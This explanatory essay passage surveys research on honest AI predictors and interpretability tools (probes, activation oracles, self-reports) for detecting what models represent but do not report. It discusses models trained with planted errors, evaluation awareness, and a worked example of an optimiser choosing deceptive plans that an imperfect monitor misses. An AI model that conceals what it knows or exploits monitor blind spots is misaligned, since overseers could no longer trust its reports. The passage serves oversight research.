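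*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system to estimate probabilities without rewarding it for pleasing anyone or for the effects of its answers. To separate the truth from what an observer would believe, its training data would distinguish claims from facts. The system could then give a high probability to "Carl said that this was Ana" and a low one to "this was Ana".

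Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, one whose errors are coordinated in a way that causes harm. The result doesn't cover errors caused merely by missing data, which could include a wrong answer about Ana. They also give requirements for sorting claims from facts, but no finished method. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to non-agentic systems of this kind, so the proposal's training would need something that favours the honest predictor.

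### Looking inside the model

The theorem does not cover methods that examine an AI's internal calculations, because they use more than behaviour. Researchers usually test such methods on models in which they have planted a secret or a fault, so that they know the right answer. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes experiments by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, for example when the name "Bob" appeared. They then applied simple formulas, called probes, to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. Probes in the middle layers often recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

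This is encouraging for Ana's case, since it shows that a model can represent a fact that it doesn't report. But a probe looks for one fact at a time, so researchers have developed *activation oracles*, which can answer questions in ordinary language. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that developers train a copy of the model to answer questions about activations that they feed into its first layer. They can then ask, for example, whether the original model represents its situation as a test. In principle, they could ask whether it represents Ana as dead.

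The results so far are well short of what that would require. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four oracles on finding a secret word that never appeared in the text. All four were right more often than the 1 time in 20 expected without activations. For every oracle, a randomly chosen correct answer had more than a 66% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. That helps an auditor decide which answers to check first, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. The study also cites a finding by Jakkli and colleagues that half of the oracles' free-form answers were too general to check.

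An oracle can also fail on particular subjects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that develop blind spots for specific concepts after further training. An oracle might therefore do well on average but still miss the fact that matters.

Other methods rely on the model's own explanations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, honest persona that can access the model's internal states. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses activations when training a model to describe its hidden behaviour. An auditor can then question the model in plain English.

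All these methods face a version of the original problem. If developers train a probe or an oracle only on cases that people can check, it may learn to detect what a person would believe instead of what the model represents as true. Some probes avoid human labels by searching for structure that true and false statements should have, but developers still need a reason to think the structure they find represents truth. Experiments with planted secrets help because the researchers know things that the oracle's input doesn't reveal, but it is uncertain how well success on a secret word carries over to a fact like Ana's death, which the AI may represent in unfamiliar terms.

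If the designers built these answers into the score, the answers would also need to be very accurate. Suppose an AI that maximises the score considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 secretly replace Ana with someone happier. An oracle that detects 95% of the replacements misses five. If each of those five scores 40 points more than any plan that leaves Ana alone, the AI will choose one of them.
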